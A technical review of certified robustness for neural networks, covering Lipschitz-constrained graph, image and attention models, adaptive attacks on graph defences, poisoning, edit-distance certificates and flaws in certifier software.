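The constraint clearly has a large effect. Zhang does not explain how ERNN's designers calculated the figures, so it is unclear whether the lower row confirms that ERNN is 1-Lipschitz. If they measured slopes at sampled inputs, the true constants could be higher. For example, a Weibull curve with α = 0.5 and λ = 1 has a slope above 10 only within about 0.002 of its shift, and a sample could easily miss that region.

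A similar question affects two tests that did not use graphs. In the first, ERNN classified handwritten digits with 97% accuracy, compared with 94% for BCOP and 91% for GroupSort. The second used three-layer networks to estimate the Wasserstein distance on the digits, and ERNN scored 7.19, BCOP 5.82 and GroupSort 2.31. A higher score is better when the networks have the same Lipschitz limit, but a network that exceeds the limit also scores higher. Zhang does not report Lipschitz constants for the networks in this test, so ERNN's result could reflect greater expressiveness, a constant above 1, or both.

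#### No certified radii

No certified radius or certified accuracy was reported for these experiments, although the radius of a 1-Lipschitz classifier can be computed from a single evaluation. Suppose a network is 1-Lipschitz in the 2-norm and reads a whole adjacency matrix at once. Changing one edge alters two entries, which moves the input by a distance of √2. The margin between the top two scores can then shrink by at most √2 × √2 = 2, so the decision provably stays the same if the margin exceeds 2. For MUTAG, where the attack changed about one edge per graph, the share of correctly classified graphs with a margin above 2 would have given a guaranteed minimum accuracy under any attack of that size. The reported 78.8% is the accuracy under the RL-S2V attack only.

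### Why fixed attacks can flatter a defence

The ERNN paper describes no attack designed specifically for ERNN. It uses existing attacks, none of which exploits the Weibull curve or the constraint on the weights. These attacks find changes that harm some other model. A defence can withstand those changes just because it processes the graph differently, and may still be vulnerable to others.

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) surveyed 49 defences and found that almost none had been tested against an adaptive attack. To test how much this matters, they chose seven defences before running any experiments and designed an attack for each. ERNN's classification tests compare it with three of the seven: Pro-GNN, GRAND and GCN-SVD.

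An attack on the defence GCN-SVD shows how adaptive attacks work. GCN-SVD replaces the adjacency matrix with a simplified version that keeps only the strongest patterns, on the theory that an attacker's edges mostly affect the weaker ones. This filter undoes many of the changes that ordinary attacks make. Mujkanovic and colleagues estimated how well each possible edge fits the strong patterns and steered the attack towards edges that the filter would keep. Changing 2% of the edges in Cora ML, a citation network, then pushed accuracy below 24%. They took about three days to build a first working version of this attack, and half an hour to build one against another defence, which removes edges between dissimilar nodes.

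Adaptive attacks lowered the measured robustness of the seven defences by 40% on average. Robustness was measured as the area under the curve of accuracy against the number of changed edges. For attacks on the whole graph, only accuracy above that of a model that ignores edges was counted. Almost half of the defences did worse than an ordinary GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues had tuned the defences to better withstand the new attacks, so careless tuning does not explain these results. Their experiments cover node classification, and the drop may differ in size for matching or for whole graphs.

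#### Attacks that do not need gradients

An adaptive test of ERNN would have to deal with its flat activation function. In the repaired version with c = 1, the slope at z = 5 is only 0.7%, so a gradient-based attack would get almost no signal through such a unit, even if removing an edge could bring z down to zero and change the unit's output from 0.99 to 0. The network could then appear robust because the attack missed the harmful edges.

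*EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that doesn't use gradients. It starts with many random sets of edge changes and measures the model's accuracy under each one. It then keeps the most harmful sets, combines parts of them, makes some random changes and repeats. Because it needs only the model's outputs, it adapts to any defence without being redesigned. It lowered accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best earlier attack, and more computing time made it stronger. Tests with older attacks therefore probably overstate the robustness of many graph models, including undefended ones.

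#### The choice of targets and models

Even with fixed attacks, the choice of target nodes can have a large effect on a test's outcome. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) found this in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, which compared seven attacks on six graphs, using both ordinary and defended networks, in more than 453,000 training runs. Most earlier studies chose targets by their margins or at random, which tends to leave out nodes with many neighbours. When Ngo and colleagues included such nodes, the attacks fooled undefended networks on only 5% to 28% of them.

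The attacked network's settings also affected how well attacks worked. Researchers often attack a network with fixed settings, although anyone using it in practice would tune it first. On two citation graphs, tuning generally made the neural networks easier to attack, while on a third it sometimes made them harder. For one combination of attack and network, the misclassification rate differed by 15.3% on average between fixed and tuned settings.

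Ngo and colleagues also tried a simple attack, which chooses nodes by their features and number of neighbours, then changes their edges. It was one of the weakest attacks on undefended neural networks, but against defended ones it did the most damage in 19 of 45 evasion tests and 18 of 45 poisoning tests on the citation networks. The more elaborate attacks choose edges that harm a substitute model, and a defence may remove those same edges, so a defence that stops an elaborate attack may still fail against a simple one.

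A perfect score can also be misleading. On the Chameleon graph, where edges mostly join nodes of different classes, no attack changed any decision of GNNGuard, a defence that prunes edges. GNNGuard had removed every edge in the graph, which left the attacks nothing to exploit but also lost the network all the information in the edges.

Ngo and colleagues did not test attacks designed for each defence, because they assume that attackers don't know which defence they face. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how the defences would do against such attacks. They ran one attack both on a substitute model and directly on the defended networks, and the results differed only slightly. This suggests that aiming an existing attack at a defence is not always enough to test it well. Mujkanovic and colleagues had to rebuild parts of their attacks to fit the defence, and tune them at length.

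Adaptive tests can also support a defence. In *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained detectors to recognize and remove an attacker's edges, then designed attacks to evade those detectors. The attacks weakened the defence but became ineffective against an ordinary GCN. Li and colleagues conclude that edges natural enough to escape detection tend to do less harm. Adaptive tests are still not routine in graph research, and *GPromptShield* (2026) still describes adaptive attacks as a proposed new standard.

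## What the guarantee costs in accuracy

ERNN's published test results include no certified accuracy, but researchers who build 1-Lipschitz image classifiers routinely report it, on the same few datasets and at the same radii. They report it alongside clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. The difference between the two is one measure of the accuracy lost to the guarantee. Another is the clean accuracy a network loses in exchange for wider margins.

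### How small a certified change is

The usual radius is 36/255, or about 0.14, in the 2-norm over the whole image. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, so an attacker who changes one colour value of one pixel by 36 steps reaches this limit. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. If the attacker spreads the change evenly across them, each value moves by 36/√3,072, or about 0.65 of a step.

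In a larger picture, the same radius allows a smaller change to each value when the change is spread evenly. In a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a radius of 36/255 allows an even change of 0.09 of a step, and a radius of 1 allows 0.66 of a step, both too small for a person to notice.

### Why fitting every point narrows the margins

Dividing a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes the network 1-Lipschitz without changing its decisions. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues conclude in *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) that the constraint does not limit which decision boundaries a classifier can have. To show this, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which a network can only memorize. The constraint limits how fast the scores change, and therefore how wide the margins can be where different classes lie close together.

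Suppose a classifier has one input and one score f, which is positive for class A and negative for class B. The training points at 0, 1 and 2 are in class A, and the one at 1.1 is in class B. If f has a slope of at most 1, the certified radius at x is |f(x)|.

| Score function | Correct | Correct and certified at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) = \|x − 1.1\| − 0.05 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| f(x) = 1 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

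The first function fits the point at 1.1, which leaves its neighbour at 1 with a radius of only 0.05. The second function does not fit the point at 1.1 but certifies the rest. No classifier can certify both points at radius 0.5, because they are only 0.1 apart and have different labels.

The loss function determines which of these solutions training leads to. The standard choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. For a point of class A it equals log(1 + exp(−τf)), where τ is a fixed scale, normally 1. With τ = 1, training pushes up a correct score of 0.5 with strength 0.38 and a wrong score of −0.1 with strength 0.52, so it widens safe margins almost as strongly as it corrects mistakes. With τ = 16, the strengths divided by τ are 0.0003 and 0.83, so nearly all of the push goes towards correcting mistakes.

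The loss temperature τ matters much more for a 1-Lipschitz network than for an unconstrained one, which can get the same effect as raising τ by making its weights larger. Béthune and colleagues partly blame the default of τ = 1 for the poor accuracy in earlier work. After tuning the loss, they reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a network of only 0.4 million parameters. In their experiments, the settings with the highest clean accuracy had lower certified accuracy.

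Changing only the loss can raise a 1-Lipschitz network's clean accuracy while eliminating its certified accuracy. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained one 1-Lipschitz architecture on CIFAR-10 with a loss that divides the scores by their standard deviation plus a constant t. With t = 0, halving all the scores halves the margins but does not change the loss, so the loss does not favour wide margins. The network reached 93.2% clean accuracy and 0.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. With t = 0.1, it reached 76.8% clean accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy at the same radius.

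### Losses that set a target margin

Certifying a radius ε with a 1-Lipschitz network requires a margin of √2ε, which is 0.20 for ε = 36/255. The hinge loss, max(0, √2ε − M), measures how far an image's margin M falls short of this target. Images beyond the target no longer influence training, while all others are pushed equally strongly towards a larger margin, whether they are just short of the target or badly misclassified.

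Offset cross-entropy subtracts an offset m from the correct class's score, so a margin of exactly m counts as a tie. It then divides all the scores by a temperature t, so a small t acts like a large τ. With two classes, m = 0.2 and a margin of 0.5, training still pushes the margin up with strength 0.23 if t = 0.25, but only 0.002 if t = 0.05. Brau and colleagues report that higher temperatures raise certified accuracy at large radii but lower clean accuracy.

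GloRo adds an extra class that stands for "not certified". Its score is the runner-up's score plus √2ε, where ε is the target radius, and ordinary cross-entropy treats it as another wrong class. If the top two classes score 3.1 and 2.4 and ε is 0.5, the extra class scores 3.11, slightly more than the top class, so training widens the margin. EMMA instead adjusts the scores of the wrong classes separately for each image. This requires a wide margin over whichever wrong class currently scores close to the correct one, and puts less emphasis on those that score far below it.

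Lai and colleagues designed the logit annealing loss for BRONet because they doubted that a 1-Lipschitz network can widen all its margins at once. The loss multiplies offset cross-entropy by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability of the correct class after the offset. With β = 2, this factor is 0.25 for an image with p = 0.5 and 0.01 for one with p = 0.9. Training therefore soon stops widening margins that are already large.

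The theoretical argument is that a small Lipschitz constant limits a network's ability to fit arbitrary labels, which sets a lower bound on the margin loss. For real images this bound is too low to rule anything out, because it depends on the average length of an input, which is far above 1. The measurements on CIFAR-100 are more informative. An earlier method that rewards wider margins without limit raised the median certified radius from 0.258 to 0.275, but it also raised the variance from 0.073 to 0.100, so much of the gain went to images that were already safe. Logit annealing raised the median to 0.284 with a variance of 0.080.

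### Results on CIFAR-10

LipNeXt, the network without convolutions, has the best results. Hu and colleagues trained it with the EMMA loss, using 32 blocks and 1,024 to 2,896 channels. The table compares it with BRONet, the 2022 AOL network, and a 2021 network by Asher Trockman and Zico Kolter that uses the Cayley transform. All figures are percentages of the test images, and only the last row uses extra training images.

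| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, 1,024 channels | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, 2,048 channels | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
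| LipNeXt, 2,896 channels, generated images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

The AOL network has the lowest clean accuracy and, among networks trained without extra images, the highest certified accuracy at 108/255. It certifies 68% of its correct answers at that radius, while LipNeXt with 2,048 channels certifies 51%. The ranking of the networks therefore depends on the radius, even for the two smaller versions of LipNeXt. The wider one does better at 36/255 but worse at both larger radii.

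AOL's strength at large radii probably comes more from its loss, offset cross-entropy with a temperature, than from its layers. SLL, which uses the same rescaling as AOL, also did well in its original form, with 47.1% certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255. But when Lai and colleagues tested seven kinds of layer in the same architecture, with the same loss and extra images, SLL reached 53.3% at that radius, slightly below the 54.5% for BRONet's layer.

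At a radius of 36/255, the certified accuracy of the seven kinds of layer in that comparison differed by less than two points. The Cayley layer reached 77.7%, compared with 61.4% in the 2021 network. So most of the progress since 2021 must have come from better architectures, losses and data, and little from new ways of making a matrix orthogonal.

### Results on ImageNet

Accuracy is much lower on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. LipNeXt with two billion parameters reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. For a radius of 1, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network of the same size with a target radius of 1.5. It reached 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy. Training for the larger radius thus lowered clean accuracy by 16 points, and the network still failed to certify almost half of the images it classified correctly.

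The earlier LiResNet, with 51 million parameters, had reached only 18.8% and 14.2% at radius 1. BRONet, with 86 million parameters and two million generated images, certified 40.7% at radius 36/255, just half a point less than a LipNeXt model more than 20 times its size that used no extra images.

### What size and data add

Hu and colleagues tested how network size affects certified accuracy on 400 of the ImageNet classes, at radius 1. Raising the number of channels from 1,024 to 4,096, which multiplies the parameters by 16, raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, or about 1.8 points for each doubling of the parameters. Depth helped less. With 2,048 channels, going from 8 to 32 blocks added 3.8 points, but going from 32 to 128 added only 0.6.

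When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt further on CIFAR-10 without adding data, clean accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell. They attribute the fall to overfitting on a small dataset (50,000 training images), and countered it by adding images generated by a diffusion model. Hu, Leino and colleagues had already combined such images with larger networks in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023), and improved on earlier certified accuracy by up to 8.5 points.

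Prach and Lampert isolated the effect of the amount of data by training on parts of CIFAR-10. They made proportionally more passes through smaller parts, so every run took the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified accuracy at 36/255. More computation on the same data added much less, and its benefit levelled off.

Generated images have improved accuracy by less than this per doubling of the training set. Adding four million of them raised BRONet's certified accuracy from 70.6% to 78.3%, or about 1.2 points for each of more than six doublings. Gains have to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%, and Prach and Lampert suggest that the generated images may also be of lower quality. They saw the gains taper off for networks of fixed size.

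The extra images can also carry information from outside CIFAR-10. For the 2023 results, a model trained on 940 million images filtered the generated images, so those results do not show what a network can learn from CIFAR-10 alone.

### Comparisons with other defences

Published figures for different defences often look comparable but aren't. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports some of its CIFAR-10 results for radii in the 1-norm. A radius of 1 in that norm guarantees a radius of only 0.018 in the 2-norm, about an eighth of 36/255.

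Prach and Lampert did compare randomized smoothing with 1-Lipschitz networks at the same norm and radius. They added noise with a standard deviation σ of 1/8 to each pixel value. The radius of a smoothed classifier is

(σ/2) × (Ψ⁻¹(p₁) − Ψ⁻¹(p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of noisy copies that go to the two leading classes, and Ψ⁻¹ converts a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve. If only two classes receive votes, certifying 36/255 takes a majority of about 87%. As the number of generated training images grew, the estimated accuracy of smoothing continued to rise well. These were estimates from 1,000 noisy copies per image, without the allowance for sampling error that a certificate needs.

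Brau and colleagues point out that smoothing is itself a Lipschitz constraint, because Ψ⁻¹ of each smoothed probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. This bound depends only on the noise, so developers can start from a strong ordinary classifier. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, a 2025 paper on smoothing for ImageNet, starts from a classifier with 88.6% clean accuracy, though noise lowers this even before certification.

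Smoothing needs so many evaluations, however, that most researchers test it on at most 1,000 images. Hu and colleagues also object that up to 0.1% of its certificates may be false, which is too many for security-critical uses in their view. They chose radius 1 on ImageNet because work on smoothing often uses it, but their table compares LipNeXt only with other Lipschitz networks. The table is therefore no evidence that LipNeXt certifies more images than smoothing does.

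For adversarial training, Brau and colleagues cite a record of 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. This figure is for the ∞-norm and counts images that withstood known attacks. A common limit in that norm, 8/255 per pixel value, allows changes about 12 times as long in the 2-norm as the 36/255 limit does. Comparing the 74% with LipNeXt's 81.7% therefore doesn't show which method is more robust.

### Constraint, training or data

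Human vision is both accurate and robust to tiny changes, so better classifiers than existing 1-Lipschitz networks should be possible. Researchers long suspected that the Lipschitz constraint limited these networks' performance. In their work on N-shaped activations, Prach and Lampert still wrote that fitting the training data seemed harder than generalizing from it.

Their later experiments contradict this for CIFAR-10. After 3,000 passes without random cropping or flipping of the images, a 1-Lipschitz network certified nearly all of the training images at a radius of 1, seven times the usual radius. The training images are therefore far enough apart for wide margins, and the network has enough capacity to achieve those margins. Its certified accuracy on test images was much worse. Prach and Lampert add that a much larger training set would need a larger network, and LipNeXt's steady gains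 from extra channels suggest that capacity still matters on ImageNet.

Better training has brought modest gains. On ImageNet, switching an existing network to logit annealing raised certified accuracy from 35.3% to 36.6% at 36/255, and from 16.9% to 18.7% at 108/255. Clean accuracy also rose by half a point, so the certified gains did not come from giving up clean accuracy.

Of the possible causes of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10, a shortage of training data has the strongest evidence, and Prach and Lampert offer an explanation for why robust classifiers need more data. They construct a problem in which every input has many large features, each 1 or −1, and one tiny feature whose sign gives the label. An ordinary classifier uses the tiny feature and is always right. A small perturbation can erase that feature, so a robust classifier must predict the label from the large ones. An arbitrary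 rule links the large features to the label, and the classifier can learn it only by seeing most of their combinations. With 20 large features there are about a million combinations, and each further feature doubles the number.

CIFAR-10 has a somewhat similar structure. Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the images vary along them. The directions after the first 512 contain only 2% of the variance in total, yet an ordinary network reached 85% test accuracy using them alone. Using only the first 16, which contain 72% of the variance, gave 43%. When the directions between these two groups were removed, an ordinary network still reached 86%, but the certified accuracy of a 1-Lipschitz network fell from 62% to 35%.

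Adversarial training is further evidence of this, since it needs enormous amounts of data even though it does not constrain the weights. The network with the record robust accuracy, 74%, was trained on 300 million generated images. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that raising this accuracy to a plateau of about 90% would take around a billion times as much computation.

Collecting more images of the same kind is unlikely to be enough. Prach and Lampert estimated how quickly the distance from a test image to the nearest training image shrinks as the dataset grows. By their estimate, CIFAR-10 would need at least 10³¹ images to bring that distance down to about 1, at which point copying the nearest training image's label would be a robust method.

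## Changes and systems the guarantee does not cover

A certified radius covers only changes to the input, measured in one norm. More data and better training could widen the radius but would not make it cover other kinds of change. The guarantee also depends on three assumptions, any of which can fail in practice: the weights stay fixed, every layer has a finite Lipschitz constant, and the computer's arithmetic is exact.

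### Poisoned training data

Suppose a network outputs wx, with a single weight w between −1 and 1, where a positive score means class A and a negative score means class B. The training points are 0.01 in class A and −0.01 in class B. Training makes their margins as large as possible, which gives w = 1. An attacker who swaps the two points moves each by only 0.02, but training then gives w = −1. The score of a test input at x = 5 changes from 5 to −5. Both networks are 1-Lipschitz and have a certified radius of 5 at this input, but for opposite classes.

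The second certificate is valid, since no smaller change to the input alters the poisoned network's decision. But it does not compare that network with the one that clean data would have produced. Such a comparison needs a limit on how far poisoning moves the weights, and another on how far the new weights move the output. The limit on the output is easy to derive for a 1-Lipschitz network that has no biases and whose activation functions map zero to zero. Replacing one weight matrix at a time shows that the output changes by at most

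‖x‖ (‖ΔW₁‖ + ‖ΔW₂‖ + ··· + ‖ΔWₖ‖),

if the old and new matrices all have norm at most 1. In the example this gives 5 × 2 = 10, which is exact. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, point out that bounds of this kind help in designing differentially private training, which adds noise so that no single example has much influence on the result. Limiting how far the weights move is harder. Here a change of 0.02 to the data moved w by 2, the largest change possible.

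Another defence does not require analysing the weights. Developers can divide the training examples among 100 networks by a fixed rule, train each network separately with a fixed random seed, and take a majority vote. Each altered example changes at most one vote. If 60 networks vote for one class and 30 for the runner-up, each altered example narrows the lead by at most two votes, so altering 14 examples cannot change the result. For graphs, the rule can assign every possible edge to one network, and the vote then also covers edges that an attacker changes after training. However, each network learns from only about 1% of the data, and a shortage of data already seems to be the main limit on certified accuracy for CIFAR-10.

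### Changes that the norm measures badly

A handwritten 1 might be drawn as a white vertical line 21 pixels tall and one pixel wide on a black background. Turning it by 6 degrees about its centre, and rounding to whole pixels, moves the six pixels at each end sideways by one column. A reader would still see a 1, but 12 pixels have turned black and 12 have turned white, so the image has moved by √24, or about 4.9, in the 2-norm. This is about 16 times a radius of 0.3, a common choice for handwritten digits.

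A larger radius would not solve this, because any 2-norm radius large enough to include the rotated 1 also includes a 7. Adding a horizontal bar of eight pixels at the top turns the 1 into a 7 and moves the image by only √8, or about 2.8.

A 1-Lipschitz network can still certify a range of rotations by certifying several rotated copies of the image. Suppose software rotates the image smoothly, changing it by at most 1 in the 2-norm per degree. If a rotated copy has a certified radius above 0.3, its predicted class also holds for 0.3 degrees on either side. Twenty such copies, evenly spaced and with the same predicted class, can cover every angle from −6 to 6 degrees. This takes 20 evaluations instead of the one needed for an ordinary certificate, and adding a second kind of change, such as scaling, would multiply that number.

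The choice of norm also matters when an attacker can change every input value slightly, because a 2-norm radius r covers a change of only r/√d in each of d values. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) uses this conversion to compare a 2-norm certifier with an ∞-norm verifier. A 2-norm radius of 0.3 on digits with 784 pixels becomes 0.011 per value, and 0.141 on CIFAR-10 becomes 0.0025. The table converts in the other direction, from the common ∞-norm limit of 8/255, or about 0.031, per value.

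| Input | Values (d) | √d | 2-norm radius needed to cover 8/255 per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 28 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 55 | 1.74 |
| Photograph of 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 388 | 12.2 |

The LipNeXt paper reports certified accuracy for radii of up to 0.42 on CIFAR-10 and 1 on ImageNet, far below these values. A network built for the ∞-norm needs no conversion, but in ERNN that norm counts one new edge the same as a complete change of neighbours.

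### Whole edges and exact verification

A 2-norm certificate for an adjacency matrix also covers fractional changes, such as 0.3 of an edge, that no attacker can make. It can therefore fail to certify a decision that no real change of edges would alter. Bounds for message passing also get looser with depth. Exact verification considers only whole edges. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) presents a tool for this called RobLight. The user specifies which edges an attacker may change and how many, and RobLight either proves that the decision holds or finds a set of changes that alters it.

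RobLight marks every edge that could change as unknown, then computes upper and lower limits for each node's values, layer by layer. If the predicted class's lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every other class, the decision is safe. The tool also runs the network on the graph closest to the original that fits the choices about edges made so far, which may reveal a successful attack. If neither step gives an answer, it picks an unknown edge and repeats the process with that edge present and with it absent.

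Suppose a node adds up the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 from its neighbours, and an attacker may delete two edges. With all five edges unknown, the simplest lower limit for the sum is 0. But at least three edges must remain, so the sum cannot fall below 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Lu and colleagues included this tighter limit but found that it hardly affected the total running time. Starting with the edges nearest the node and reusing earlier calculations helped much more.

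RobLight was tested on four-layer networks, while earlier exact tools had not worked reliably beyond three layers. The task on Cora was to determine whether each node's class could change after 1, 2, 5 or 10 deletions, for 10,832 problems in total. For networks in which each node sums its neighbours' values, RobLight solved all but six within the five-minute limit per problem, in 0.22 seconds on average. GNNev, an earlier tool that relies on a general-purpose solver, solved 8,122 and took 23 seconds on average for those.

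RobLight can also find the exact number of deletions that a decision withstands, whereas a Lipschitz bound gives only a lower limit. Of Cora's 2,708 nodes, 580 could change class after a single deletion, while 1,447 kept their class whatever the attacker deleted. The tool ran out of time on 17.

The problem is NP-complete, however, and the search can double with every additional edge. In one set of tests on Cora, the search took about 2^(0.29n) steps for n removable edges. At that rate, 20 edges take about 70 steps instead of two million, but 100 edges take more than 600 million. Cora is an easy case because its nodes have only two incoming edges on average. The tests on single nodes also excluded attacks that add edges, and Cora has more than seven million places for a directed edge. Lu and colleagues allowed added edges when they classified whole graphs, but those graphs were small molecules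 and proteins. Their method covers attacks on a trained network, not poisoning.

### Certified mistakes

Murray reports both the share of test inputs that are certified and the share that are certified and correct. Subtracting the second from the first gives the share that are certified but wrong. The table gives percentages of all test inputs for five networks, before any allowance for rounding. EMNIST consists of handwritten characters, and HIGGS consists of measurements from simulated particle collisions, which the network sorts into two classes.

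| Dataset | Radius | Accuracy | Certified | Certified but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 0.3 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1 | 83.7 | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7 | 46.1 | 10.2 |
| EMNIST (62 classes) | 0.3 | 83.1 | 86.2 | 10.8 |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 71.9 | 82.9 | 20.2 |

On HIGGS, almost a quarter of the certified answers are wrong, and 72% of the network's mistakes are certified. A user who took a certificate as a sign of correctness would therefore trust most of the network's mistakes.

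Certified accuracy excludes these mistakes, but computing it requires the correct labels, which new inputs lack. Brau and colleagues write that no current approach comes close to certifying correctness.

The true answer can also change within the certified radius. In Dai and colleagues' task of counting the separate pieces of a graph, deleting one edge can split a piece in two. A network certified against that deletion must give the same count for both graphs, so at least one of its answers is wrong. Dai and colleagues could rule out such deletions by recounting the pieces, but real tasks rarely have such a simple way to check whether the right answer has changed.

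### Attention and language models

Attention is the central component of transformers, the networks behind today's leading language models. A transformer represents each word or word fragment, called a token, as a vector. An attention layer replaces each vector with a weighted average of all the vectors in the text. To compute the weights for a token, it takes the dot product of that token's vector with every vector, exponentiates the results and divides each exponential by their sum. The layer also transforms the vectors with trained matrices.

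Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant in any p-norm. Three single-number tokens, 0, M and −M, show why. The first token's dot products are all zero, so it gives the three tokens equal weight and its output is 0. If the first token increases slightly, its weights shift towards M and away from −M. A larger M makes this shift faster and the resulting average larger.

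| M | Change in the first token | Change in its output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 5.8 | 58 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 57.5 | 5,750 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 575 | 575,000 |

Limiting the weight matrices doesn't help, because it only rescales the dot products, and a larger M can offset that. Unlike in an ordinary layer, where the weights are fixed during use, the input to attention determines how strongly the tokens mix.

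*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) counters that the absence of a global constant matters little in practice, because real inputs form a finite and therefore bounded set, and attention is Lipschitz on any bounded set. Kim and colleagues accept this but object that the constant then depends on the range of the inputs. In the example above, tokens between −10 and 10 already allow a slope of 67, and two such layers would have a product bound of about 4,500.

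#### Lipschitz versions of attention

Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product in self-attention with the negative squared distance between vectors transformed by the same matrix. Distant tokens then get almost no weight, and the layer has a finite Lipschitz constant. But their bound on this constant in the 2-norm grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of tokens. With the same weights, the bound is about five times as large for 1,000 tokens as for 100. Dividing the output by the bound would make the layer 1-Lipschitz, but would also weaken the signal more in longer texts.

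LipsFormer, a later design, replaces dot products with a scaled cosine similarity and also changes the normalization layers and residual connections. Newhouse and colleagues note that it does not constrain the weight matrices during training. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) keeps standard attention and derives a local bound from the attention weights at a particular input. Other designs, such as LipNeXt, drop attention and shift values between positions instead.

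Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with limits on all their weight matrices. A model with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 10 predicted 21% of the tokens in internet text correctly, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. Their method could match the 39.4%, but only with a bound of 10²⁶⁴. With that bound, a margin of 1 would give a certified radius of roughly 10⁻²⁶⁴, which is too small to be useful. The bound is probably extremely loose, since the largest internal value on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained model. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

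#### Certificates for edited text

Even a good bound on a transformer's vectors would not directly cover typing errors. Inserting one letter at the start of a text shifts every later letter by one place, so a position-by-position comparison shows differences almost everywhere. Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, instead counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another, so "cat" and "cart" are one edit apart.

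Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, derived a Lipschitz bound under Levenshtein distance for convolutional networks that read text. The network's layers process sequences of vectors, not letters, so they used a related distance in which skipping a vector adds that vector's norm. Each convolution can multiply this distance by at most the sum of the norms of its kernel's matrices. Multiplying these limits by one for the vectors that represent letters and one for the final layer gives an upper limit on how much a single edit can change the margin. If that limit is 1 and the margin is 2.7, the decision survives any two edits.

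Their networks are 1-Lipschitz in this sense and need only one evaluation per certificate. On AG-News, a set of news articles in four topics, they correctly classified and certified 38.8% of the test texts against one edit, but only 13.9% against two. *CERT-ED* (2024) uses randomized smoothing to certify robustness under the same distance. Neither certificate is well suited to changes of wording. Replacing "good" with "excellent" takes nine edits, while inserting "not" and a space takes only four and can reverse the meaning.

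### Errors in certifiers and in arithmetic

A proof about a network does not guarantee that the software issuing the certificates is correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the certifier published with GloRo, a training method that adds an extra class for "not certified". They took an ordinary digit classifier with no special robustness and repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer while doubling those in its last layer. This left the classifier's decisions and true Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged, but the certifier then reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 MNIST test images were both correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58. They found adversarial perturbations within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

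The cause was a safeguard against division by zero. During power iteration, the program divided each vector by its length plus 0.000000001. With very small weights, the added number was larger than the length, so the vector kept shrinking and the estimated norm was too low.

The certification program had two other flaws. If all the scores were equal, it ignored every rival class and certified the decision at any radius, although such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary. When weights were close to the smallest positive numbers the computer could represent, rounding could reduce the estimated Lipschitz constant to zero, which again allowed the program to certify decisions at any radius.

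#### Estimating the norm from above

Even when implemented correctly, power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, because it measures how much the matrix stretches one vector, which may not be the vector it stretches most. It can also get stuck at a value that is too low. For the matrix diag(2, 1), whose norm is 2, power iteration starting from (0, 1) returns 1 however long it runs.

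Gram iteration starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is never below the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value. The method then repeatedly replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares every singular value, so the largest one increasingly dominates the sum. Taking a square root for each replacement restores the original scale. For diag(2, 1), whose spectral norm is 2, Gram iteration approaches the norm from above, while power iteration starting from (1, 1) approaches it from below.

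| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
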